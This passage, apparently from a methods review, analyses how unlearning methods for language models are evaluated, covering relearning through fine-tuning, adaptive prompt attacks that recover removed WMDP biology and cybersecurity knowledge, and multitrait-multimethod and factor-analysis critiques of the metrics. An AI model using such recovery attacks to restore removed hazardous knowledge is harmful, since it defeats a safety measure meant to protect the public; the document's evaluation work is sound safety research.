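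Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran a very small version of the test on TOFU. Their forget set was two authors and 40 questions, 1 per cent of the data. They retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of this set, about four questions, and scored its answers to the rest by word overlap (ROUGE-L recall, here out of 100). Separately, they retrained on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the authors. Each figure after retraining is the highest score across three learning rates (the size of each update), averaged over three runs.

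| Method | After unlearning | After training on 10% of the forget set | After training on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 87.4 | 26.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 | 23.4 |
| GradDiff | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| KLUE | 18.7 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

The original model scored 90.4. DPO is a preference-training method, and KLUE is earlier work by some of the same researchers. SSIUU, the new method they propose, discourages the model from building up neurons that merely counteract the answer.

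Training on four questions and answers can hardly teach a model the other 36, so the RMU and DPO models must have kept nearly everything. The lower scores are harder to interpret because the Llama model of Maini and colleagues scored about 36 on this scale before it was trained on any of the authors. SSIUU's 31.8 is therefore compatible with no recovery, and the scores in the forties may reflect only a little recovery.

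Also in September 2025, Singh and colleagues tested their own method, JensUn, on 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. JensUn uses a bounded loss to train a model to answer "No idea". They retrained the unlearned model on the questions about two topics, then asked it the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model answered 76 per cent of all 100 questions correctly, which would be about 46 of these 60, so roughly a fifth of the knowledge came back.

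That is far below the recovery rates reported in 2024, but this test is milder than retraining on facts about the same people, because the topics have little in common except that the model unlearned them together. Within the Salem topic, training on 10 of the 20 questions brought back the answer to one of the other 10. With so few questions, that result is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45 per cent. The published figures for both tests cover only JensUn, so they do not show how much better it is than other methods.

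### A method aimed at relearning

Xiao and colleagues wanted to explain why relearning is so easy. They recorded activations on the forget set and found their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly moved activations along the few directions with the greatest variance, and retraining reversed those moves first. Under a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the recovered share along direction k after T steps as approximately

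1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a positive constant. By the time a high-variance direction is 95 per cent recovered, one with a hundredth of its variance is only 3 per cent recovered.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning mostly affects the remaining directions. MCU can be added to existing methods, and the table shows it on top of MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of some of the model's layers away from its original direction, and CIR, an earlier technique that filters the weight updates. The researchers unlearned the whole forget set from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80 per cent of that set and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. The figures are percentage accuracy on WMDP's four-choice questions.

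| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. With all three techniques, the model scored barely above chance after retraining on biology. Its general knowledge stayed almost intact, at 64.5 per cent on the exam benchmark MMLU against 65.1 for the original.

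Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after retraining. On cybersecurity, MCU cuts that gap by about two-thirds, from 17.0 points to 5.7. But the model without MCU started below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so almost five points of its rise only brought it up to that level. After retraining, it was 12.2 points above the guessing level and the model with MCU was 6.6 points above, a reduction of nearly half. The gap and the final accuracy can also rank methods differently. On the dataset of years, MCU combined with RMU and CIR had the smallest gap (2.0 points), but MCU built on MLP Breaking had lower accuracy after retraining (30.9 against 33.7 per cent).

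### When the training text is unrelated

Retraining on unrelated text is the gentlest of the three tests and perhaps the situation that arises most often, because people fine-tune public models for many purposes. Singh and colleagues retrained several unlearned models for 600 steps on 200 general-knowledge questions, and separately on 400 retain-set questions about neighbouring events, such as other space missions when the forgotten event was the Challenger disaster. For four of these models, the table gives the percentage of forget-set questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of many wordings. KL-Div resembles JensUn but uses a different loss.

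| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These models had all gone through 400 steps of unlearning. After only 200 steps, JensUn's score was also 0 per cent, but training on neighbouring questions raised it to 23 per cent, as high as RMU's. The extra 200 steps hardly changed the score on ordinary questions but greatly reduced relearning.

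RMU's resistance to relearning depends heavily on the retraining data. Unrelated text recovered little of the removed knowledge in both this experiment and Yang and colleagues', but four questions from the forget set restored almost all of it. Across the six methods in the TOFU comparison, the rank correlation between results from the two kinds of retraining is −0.03. This is weak evidence that they measure different things, since the scores after retraining on unrelated instructions all lie between 20 and 27 and their order may be mostly noise. In the same team's second comparison, on facts about celebrities, the correlation across seven methods was 0.36 with Llama and 0.96 with Qwen, a model family from Alibaba.

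The celebrity questions had three options, and the team kept only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every method started at zero accuracy. A model that knew nothing would then get about a third of them right by guessing again at random. With Llama, all seven methods ended at or below 33.3 per cent after unrelated training, so those rises do not show that any knowledge returned, although the team presents them as recovery. With Qwen, gradient ascent reached 63.6 per cent, which guessing cannot explain.

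### Does the test put the knowledge back?

Feng and colleagues argued in 2025 that many evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive because the test adds information to the model. They cite other researchers' finding that training an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. This result shows that the knowledge survived unlearning, as is usually concluded, only if the training could not have supplied it.

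Their main evidence is that training Phi-1.5 on some of TOFU's invented authors improved its answers about others, so TOFU scores can rise after retraining even if the model kept none of the unlearned knowledge. They also found that models relearned from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, whether multiple-choice questions or running text. Retraining on WMDP restored the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers written out, particularly for NPO. Retraining may therefore partly restore the ability to pick a letter. They recommend that evaluators set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add, and report results in several formats.

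The objection is logically sound, but several of the results above are hard to explain by injection. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, accuracy on the held-out dates came back, even though learning when some events happened should not reveal when others did. The size of the effect also matters. Feng and colleagues' gain for Phi-1.5 was modest, with every plotted accuracy between roughly 47 and 60 per cent, whereas the RMU model on TOFU went from 14 to 88 in word overlap after four questions.

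Singh and colleagues gave the same 400 neighbouring questions to models unlearned with GradDiff and JensUn. If those questions had taught the removed facts, both models should have learned them, but the GradDiff model ended at 53 per cent and the JensUn model at 3 per cent. Either GradDiff had kept the facts or JensUn had made them unusually hard to learn. The second seems less likely, but the experiment does not rule it out.

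To answer the injection objection directly, a tester can give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge, and count as recovery only what the unlearned model gains beyond that model's gain. Yang and colleagues did not include such a model with their TOFU scores. Real facts usually have no retain model, but a tester can sometimes use a model older than the facts, as Feng and colleagues did with Phi-1.5. Until someone runs this control, small recoveries on TOFU or on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence, and the injection objection is strongest against the results that separate the better methods from one another.

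### Slow because damaged, or slow because hard to train

A model can also fail to relearn because it can no longer learn much. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 100 rounds of gradient ascent at a moderate learning rate cut accuracy on the forget set to 9.1 per cent, and retraining on that set restored it to 80.0 per cent. At six times that learning rate, accuracy fell to zero and retraining raised it to only 2.1 per cent. The second model's accuracy on the retain set was only 1.8 per cent after retraining, and its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 39.6 per cent to zero and did not recover. Judged by relearning speed alone, it would still be far more robust than the first model.

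Damage does not always slow relearning, however. Deeb and Roger strengthened unlearning until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 per cent, and the model still recovered the held-out facts. Of the four models from Singh and colleagues in the table above, GradDiff recovered the most, even though it gave the worst general answers. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 15 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. JensUn scored 53 per cent on the same measure, so general damage is unlikely to explain its slow relearning.

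*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also describes a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse. A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and retraining on retain-set text half the size of the forget set raised it only to 46.9 per cent. That is too little text to show much, because the collapsed model in the earlier table, which eventually recovered, was still at 45.2 per cent with slightly more data. In a second run, retraining on a full-sized set of unrelated text raised accuracy only from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent. This is better evidence, but the model had kept most of its general ability, so unrelated text had less damage to repair.

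Even an undamaged model may relearn slowly without having lost the knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, a change along a low-variance direction can be reversed, but this takes many more steps. (They argue separately that some of these changes would survive unlimited retraining, because the updates along such directions tend to cancel out.) MCU may therefore work partly by making suppression harder to undo. That is valuable protection for someone releasing a model's weights, but it may not be enough for someone who has to delete a person's data.

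To check whether slow relearning comes from general damage, a tester can also train the model on new facts. Suppose a retain model learns the facts about 20 TOFU authors in 100 steps and the unlearned model needs 200. The tester then invents 20 more authors and trains both models on them. If the unlearned model again needs twice as many steps, it learns slowly in general. If it learns the new authors as quickly as the retain model, its slowness is specific to the removed facts. That would suggest over-forgetting, a trace of the deletion that would not appear in a model that had never learned those facts.

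Unrelated text cannot teach a model about new authors, so tests that retrain on it need to use facts known to be hidden as a control instead. The tester could train the unlearned model to refuse questions about ten authors from the retain set, then run the same retraining on unrelated text. If the answers about those ten return and Ben-David's birthplace does not, that is some evidence that the birthplace was removed rather than hidden. If none of them return, the retraining was too weak to reveal hidden knowledge in that model, and its low score cannot be used to judge whether "Tel Aviv" is still there.

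## Comparing the rankings with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Published rankings of unlearning methods agree in some studies and conflict in others, and both results are hard to interpret. Two tests may agree because both measure how much knowledge a model has kept, or only because they use the same questions and judge. Psychologists had this problem with questionnaires and ratings, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart.

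### The matrix and its four criteria

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait, which the tester wants to measure, and a method of measuring it. Both affect the score. For example, people who tend to agree with whatever statement they read score high on any questionnaire that counts agreement as a sign of the trait. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. To detect it, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods, using every method on every trait.

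Suppose 200 people fill in questionnaires about their anxiety, shyness and tidiness, and each has a friend rate them on the same three traits. The correlations in the table are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of the same test.

| | Anxiety (self) | Shyness (self) | Tidiness (self) | Anxiety (friend) | Shyness (friend) | Tidiness (friend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
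| Anxiety (self) | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Shyness (self) | 0.45 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Tidiness (self) | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | |
| Anxiety (friend) | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.86) | | |
| Shyness (friend) | 0.28 | **0.58** | 0.08 | 0.48 | (0.84) | |
| Tidiness (friend) | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.27 | 0.22 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske check four things in such a table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods (in bold) should correlate well above zero. Here the lowest is 0.55.
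2. Each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. The highest of those is 0.30.
3. Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The highest of those is 0.48.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method. Here anxiety and shyness are always the most closely related pair, and shyness and tidiness the least.

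The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. The table also gives a rough idea of method variance. Anxiety and shyness correlate 0.45 when both scores come from questionnaires, but about 0.29 when one comes from a questionnaire and the other from a friend.

Real data are seldom this tidy. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that there was a general trait of good character.

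### Tests that are both traits and methods

For unlearning, it isn't obvious what the traits and methods are. If the trait is stored knowledge, relearning speed is a method, because fine-tuning is one way of detecting that knowledge. But a developer may also care about resistance to fine-tuning for its own sake, for instance before releasing a model's weights, and then it is a trait. The other three measures are ambiguous in the same way.

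Campbell and Fiske wrote that the distinction between trait and method depends on the tester's intent, and they used old data to show that the choice can change the conclusion. Six subtests measured memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each once with social content and once with abstract content. When social intelligence was treated as the trait, its three measures correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, less than they correlated with many measures of other things. When comprehension and vocabulary were treated as the traits and the type of content as the method, the same correlations gave some support for both traits. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend treating traits and methods as equally substantive from the start, because what one researcher calls a method may be what another wants to study.

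If the four unlearning tests are four methods of measuring one trait, the matrix needs a second trait to assess discriminant validity. General damage to the model would be a natural choice. A tester could measure it with plain questions about retained facts, repeated samples of the same questions, the speed of learning new facts, and adaptive prompts designed to elicit retained facts the model no longer states. If the four tests instead measure four traits, each trait needs at least two methods. The tester could score every test with both a judge and answer probabilities, or run every test on two knowledge targets.

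The studies of unlearning discussed so far fill only parts of either matrix. Campbell and Fiske found the same in psychology, where most published data consisted of one trait measured two ways or several traits measured one way. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models, but it pairs each of its nine metrics with a single trait and a single method, so there are no crossed measurements to compare.

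### What happened when researchers tried this on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The benchmarks were not designed to cross traits with methods, so the researchers grouped each one by what its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly, and whether benchmarks in different groups agreed less. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and four more whose answer format had distorted the rankings.

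Safety benchmarks often failed the first check because many correlations between benchmarks meant to measure the same property, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks failed the second check because reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks within each group correlated with one another.

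The most important finding for unlearning is that two benchmarks scored the same way tended to agree even if they were supposed to measure different things. Desai and colleagues took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and tried to predict how strongly each pair would correlate from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they only distinguished scoring by a language model from all other scoring, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

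They also found benchmarks that seemed to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that it cannot be determined. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An unlearning researcher could similarly check whether a forgetting score correlates more strongly with general damage than with other tests of removal.

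Weak correlations in this study do not prove that the benchmarks are bad. A concept like bias may have several dimensions, and benchmark makers often define their concepts vaguely, as Desai and colleagues point out. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which could be raising many of the correlations among capability benchmarks.

### The claim that robustness to attack is orthogonal

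Rybak and colleagues called robustness to adversarial prompts "orthogonal" to established metrics. Taken literally, this means the measures are uncorrelated, so a method's score on plain questions would not help predict its score on adversarial prompts.

Their argument rests on a comparison of NPO with SimNPO. On WMDP's biology questions, the two methods had almost the same forgetting score (one minus accuracy), at 0.73 and 0.75, and their relearning curves over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning had similar shapes. But the adaptive attack succeeded on 60 per cent of the questions for NPO and only 33 per cent for SimNPO. On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues describe the two methods' forgetting scores as broadly similar, but the order under attack was reversed, with success rates of 36.25 per cent for NPO and 60 per cent for SimNPO.

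For the models they tested, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. If the questions are independent, the gap is about four times its standard error on WMDP and about seven times on TOFU. But two methods are too few to establish a correlation. Unless there is a tie, any two scores rank two methods in either the same order or opposite orders, so the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1.

The paper's tables cover more methods than these two. The rank correlations below are new calculations from those tables, not figures from the paper. The forgetting scores are coded so that higher values mean more forgetting, and "resistance" means a low attack success rate.

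| Scores compared | Knowledge target | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage over 1,000 samples and adaptive-attack recovery | TOFU | 7 | 0.98 |
| Leakage over 1,000 samples and adaptive-attack recovery | WMDP | 6 | 0.94 |
| Forgetting by accuracy and resistance to attack | WMDP | 6 | 0.84 |
| Forgetting by ROUGE and resistance to attack | TOFU | 5 | 0.87 |
| Forgetting by probability and resistance to attack | TOFU | 5 | −0.10 |
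| Forgetting by extraction and resistance to attack | TOFU | 5 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive-attack recovery on TOFU and on WMDP | Both | 5 | 0.05 |

Most of these results look far from orthogonal. The six methods on WMDP form 15 pairs. The forgetting score and the attack rank 12 of these pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, and the remaining pair is tied on forgetting. NPO and SimNPO are among the 12, so on WMDP the forgetting score ranks them correctly but understates the gap between them.

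Five methods have both kinds of score on TOFU, which gives ten pairs to compare. Eight pairs have the same order under ROUGE and under attack, and one pair is tied under attack. Only NPO and SimNPO reverse their order. The claim is therefore based on an exception to an otherwise consistent ranking, at least if forgetting is scored by ROUGE.

Rybak and colleagues also conclude, more modestly, that standard metrics do not reliably rank methods by how much an attacker can recover. This conclusion still holds, because one clear reversal is enough to show that a score is unreliable. The results provide no evidence either way about relearning speed, because the paper gives relearning curves for only these two methods.

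### The larger disagreement is between TOFU and WMDP

Five methods appear in the attack results for both benchmarks: GradDiff, IdkNLL, IdkDPO, NPO and SimNPO. Rybak and colleagues tested each with one plain query, with 1,000 samples and with the adaptive attack. These results are enough for a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, again calculated from their tables.

| | TOFU, plain | TOFU, sampled | TOFU, attack | WMDP, plain | WMDP, sampled |
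|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, sampled | 0.72 | | | | |
| TOFU, attack | 0.82 | 0.97 | | | |
| WMDP, plain | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | | |
| WMDP, sampled | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | |
| WMDP, attack | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose first that the kind of test is the trait and the benchmark is the method. Then each test should produce similar rankings on TOFU and WMDP. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.05 for the adaptive attack and 0.00 for repeated sampling, so the matrix fails the first criterion.

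Now suppose that the knowledge target is the trait and the kind of test is the method. Different tests of the same target correlate between 0.72 and 1.00, and all other correlations are close to zero, including those for the same test on different targets. The matrix easily meets the first three criteria. (The fourth needs at least three traits.) On this reading, the three tests measure roughly one property within each benchmark, but that property differs between benchmarks.

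That would be surprising, and it is probably too simple, because the TOFU and WMDP comparisons differed in much more than the knowledge involved. The TOFU models had about 1 billion parameters and the WMDP models 8 billion. The models learned TOFU's invented facts during fine-tuning and WMDP's facts during ordinary training. On TOFU, a language model judged written answers, while on WMDP, the testers looked at the probabilities of four answer letters. The WMDP models also came ready-made from another research group, which may have trained the same methods to a different extent.

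Most of the disagreement comes from two methods. SimNPO leaked the most of the five on TOFU but almost the least on WMDP. IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know", held up fairly well on TOFU, where the attack recovered 22 per cent, but did worst of all on WMDP, where the attack recovered 93 per cent.

The change of answer format could explain IdkNLL's results. This method teaches a new reply without directly pushing down the old one. On TOFU its written answers reveal almost nothing, yet it still gives the correct answers an average probability of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.06 for SimNPO. A test that reads only the written reply will miss this, and a test that reads probabilities may not. (Predictable words account for some of that 0.55, so it is not proof of surviving knowledge.)

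If format is the cause, probability scores on TOFU should predict resistance to attack on WMDP better than ROUGE scores do. This holds across the five methods with the necessary scores, where the rank correlation with resistance is 0.50 for forgetting measured by probability and −0.80 for forgetting measured by ROUGE. With five methods this is only a hint, but it suggests that part of the apparent difference between knowledge targets is a difference between scoring replies and scoring probabilities. Scoring the same models in both ways on both targets would test this directly.

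### The forgetting scores disagree with one another

The same distinction may explain why forgetting on TOFU predicts resistance to attack when forgetting is scored with ROUGE (0.87) but not with probability (−0.10) or extraction (0.10). All three score the same test, so they should converge. Across the six methods with all three scores, probability and extraction correlate at 0.70, but ROUGE barely correlates with either probability (−0.09) or extraction (0.12).

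IdkNLL accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between ROUGE and the other two measures. It has the highest forgetting score by ROUGE (0.98) and the lowest by probability (0.45) and by extraction (0.74). Without it, ROUGE correlates 0.60 with probability and 0.97 with extraction. The correlation with resistance to attack also rises, from −0.10 to 0.40 for probability and from 0.10 to 0.80 for extraction, though only four methods are left.

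Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait fail to agree: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The second and third both seem possible here. Probability may be a poor measure of forgetting, or "forgetting on ordinary questions" may cover two things that differ under IdkNLL: whether the model says the answer and how much probability it still assigns to it. The correlation of −0.10 does not show that forgetting and resistance to attack are separate properties, because the forgetting scores do not agree with each other. The negative correlation that Dorna and colleagues found between memorization and privacy had a similar weakness, because much of it came from how they scored memorization.

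The scoring method does not always matter this much. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* scored leakage after relearning with keywords, the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and a language model judge. The three scores correlated at 0.99 or higher. All three are based on the model's written output, however, so the result does not show that they would agree with a score based on probabilities.

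### What the tests have in common

The high correlations also need some scepticism, because on TOFU the plain query, the repeated samples and the adaptive attack all used the same judge. If the judge's errors favour some methods over others, all three scores will move together. For example, if the same errors account for half of the variance in each of two scores and the rest is unrelated, the scores will correlate at 0.5 even though the tests share only the judge.

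The judge cannot fully explain the agreement, because the tests on WMDP agreed just as closely without one. But those tests shared a set of 100 questions and a scoring method, which could also have increased their agreement.

Rybak and colleagues also write that their repeated-sampling test used the same attack prompt as the adaptive search, without the revisions. Because the two searches start from similar material, the correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 may overstate how well sampling answers to a plain question would predict the results of an attack. Reisizadeh and colleagues did find, using leak@k, that rankings from sampling plain questions are stable.

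The plain query and the attack also partly overlap, because the search begins with the plain question and stops if that works. This could matter a great deal on WMDP. GradDiff, for example, scored 21 per cent on the plain questions and 31 per cent under attack, so most of the successes counted under attack needed no attack. Subtracting the plain score from the attack score removes this overlap and leaves only what the attack added. Across the six methods on WMDP, that gain still has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the plain score, so the overlap does not seem to produce the agreement.

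### Two attacks on the same models

A third possibility is that adaptive-attack recovery is not one trait either. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods of removing facts about real people from Llama 2, using ordinary questions and two attacks. One attack put up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real question. The other, which requires access to the weights, added vectors to the input and adjusted them until the model began its reply as if it were going to answer.

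The published scores combine word overlap with GPT-4's judgement of how much each answer reveals. The rank correlations calculated from these scores are 0.76 between resistance on ordinary questions and resistance to the first attack, 0.52 between resistance on ordinary questions and resistance to the second, and only 0.43 between resistance to the two attacks. If resistance to attack were a single trait distinct from forgetting, results on the two attacks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with results on ordinary questions.

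A method that only instructs the model not to discuss the person had extreme scores under both attacks. It scored 82.9 out of 100 on ordinary questions, 5.0 under the first attack and 29.7 under the second. Excluding this method lowers the correlation between the two attacks to 0.14. Neither attack is the kind of search that Rybak and colleagues ran, and the first is not adaptive, so these figures show only that a result for one attack may not hold for another.

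The largest crossed design so far points to the same conclusion. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) combined five unlearning methods with three models and three knowledge targets (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) and tested the results with four attacks. Complete attack data were available for 44 or 45 unlearned models. When the models' activations were used to predict recovery, the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. This limits how strongly the attacks' results can correlate. For example, if a score correlated 0.5 with recovery under one attack and −0.5 with recovery under another, the correlation between the two attacks could not exceed 0.5.

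### How little seven methods can show

All the correlations calculated from the February tables come from between four and seven methods. A standard approximation for the 95 per cent interval around a correlation r from n cases is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

For a correlation of 0.5 from seven methods, artanh r is 0.549 and the margin is 0.98, which gives an interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. The data would be compatible with a moderate negative relationship, with none, and with a very strong positive one. The formula is rougher still for rank correlations in samples this small, but it gives an idea of the uncertainty:

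| Result | Methods | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and attack, TOFU | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Forgetting and resistance to attack, WMDP | 6 | 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
| Forgetting by probability and resistance to attack, TOFU | 5 | −0.10 | −0.90 to 0.86 |
| Attack on TOFU and attack on WMDP | 5 | 0.05 | −0.87 to 0.89 |

Only the first of these is informative. The near-zero correlation between TOFU and WMDP could easily come from two benchmarks that actually agree quite well. Five methods are too few to show that a correlation is zero, so the claim of orthogonality is just as uncertain. Narrowing the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 to roughly 0.3 to 0.65 would take about 80 cases.

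Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the methods were independent draws from a larger population. SimNPO is closely related to NPO, and IdkNLL to IdkDPO, so five methods may amount to only three or four distinct approaches.

One way to get more cases is to vary something other than the method. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wanted a separate matrix for each language model, so they gave each one two personality questionnaires using 1,250 variations of the prompt, with different biographical descriptions and instructions. They treated each variation rather like a separate respondent. For the largest model in Google's Flan-PaLM family, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average, which was 0.51 higher than the average correlation between different traits.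 For the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which was not trained to follow instructions, scores for the same trait did not correlate (0.00).

An unlearning researcher could do something similar by running each method with many settings and random seeds. This would produce hundreds of cases, but differences in training length could make all the scores rise together, so the researcher would have to calculate correlations within each method as well as across methods.

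### Unreliable scores look like separate properties

Random error lowers correlations. If two scores have a true correlation of ρ and reliabilities of a and b, and their errors are independent, the expected observed correlation is

r = ρ√(ab).

Suppose that relearning speed and adaptive-attack recovery measure the same property, so ρ is 1, but their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be about √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.65. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might take this as evidence of two related but separate properties.

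Reliabilities for unlearning tests are hard to find because most studies train one model per method and test it once. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) is a partial exception. It trained SimNPO on TOFU with three random seeds, fine-tuned each model on a tenth of the forget set and measured how much of the original answer probability came back, averaged over relearning. The results were 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324 for SimNPO alone, and 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224 with an extra component that the paper proposes. Every run with the component recovered less than every run without it, so three seeds were enough to separate these two variants.

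The reliability of a test with this much noise depends on how much the methods differ. The standard deviation between seeds, pooled across the two sets of runs, was about 0.017. If the true recovery of the methods being compared had a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability would be about 0.89. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the reliability would be only 0.57, although the test would be equally precise.

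Campbell and Fiske warned that a sample covering only a narrow range of a trait lowers both reliabilities and correlations. The harm is greatest when some traits are restricted more than others. Unlearning studies routinely use such samples, because researchers tend to keep only models that already forget well on ordinary questions. Suppose forgetting and resistance to attack correlate at 0.7 across all models. If selection halves the standard deviation of the forgetting scores, the correlation among the remaining models falls to about 0.44, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter.

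Correcting for unreliability requires more data than anyone has collected for unlearning. Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating what the indicators share, and applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria to those estimates instead of the raw scores. They demonstrated this on 25 combinations of traits and school subjects, with data from 18,047 students. A simpler correction divides the observed correlation by √(ab), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two tests, but it is inaccurate when the tests' errors are correlated. Two tests that use the same judge will share some of its mistakes, which can make the observed correlation too high, and the correction would then raise it further.

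## Factor analysis of resistance to attack

Correlations across seven methods are not enough to determine how many properties underlie the unlearning tests, but Che and colleagues had results for 65 unlearned models and 11 attacks. They concluded that resistance has only a few dimensions, which is the best published support for treating robustness as one construct. However, they used principal component analysis, which differs in important ways from the statistical model that a single construct implies.

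### The common-factor model

Suppose that one property f of each model, such as how thoroughly unlearning removed the knowledge, lies behind several scores. With every score rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the common-factor model for a single score x is

x = λf + u.

The loading λ is the correlation between the score and the factor. The unique part u contains measurement error and anything else that affects only that score. If the unique parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings.

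For example, suppose the loadings are 0.9 for resistance to adaptive prompts, 0.8 for resistance to repeated sampling and 0.5 for slowness of relearning. The three correlations are then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The squared loading for adaptive prompts is 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.45 by 0.9 gives the other two loadings, 0.8 and 0.5.

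Three scores are too few to test the model properly, because three correlations nearly always yield three loadings that fit them perfectly. The exception is a set of correlations that gives an impossible answer. If they were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the squared loading would be 0.8 × 0.7/0.4 = 1.4, and no score can share 140 per cent of its variance with a factor. With four scores there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. It requires that

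r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between scores 1 and 2, and so on. The four measures of unlearning are therefore just enough to test for a single factor, but none of the studies discussed so far reports all four for the same large set of models.

### How principal components differ from factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it has accounted for all the variance. It has no separate term for variance unique to each score. As Kearns points out, treating PCA as a factor model means assuming that every score is free of error and of anything peculiar to it.

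In the example above, the factor accounts for 57 per cent of the variance in the three scores (the average of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25), while the first principal component accounts for 69 per cent. The scores correlate with the component at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.71. Relearning's true loading is only 0.5, so PCA makes it look much more closely tied to the shared property than it is. If the three scores had nothing in common, the first component would still account for a third of the variance, whereas a common factor would account for none.

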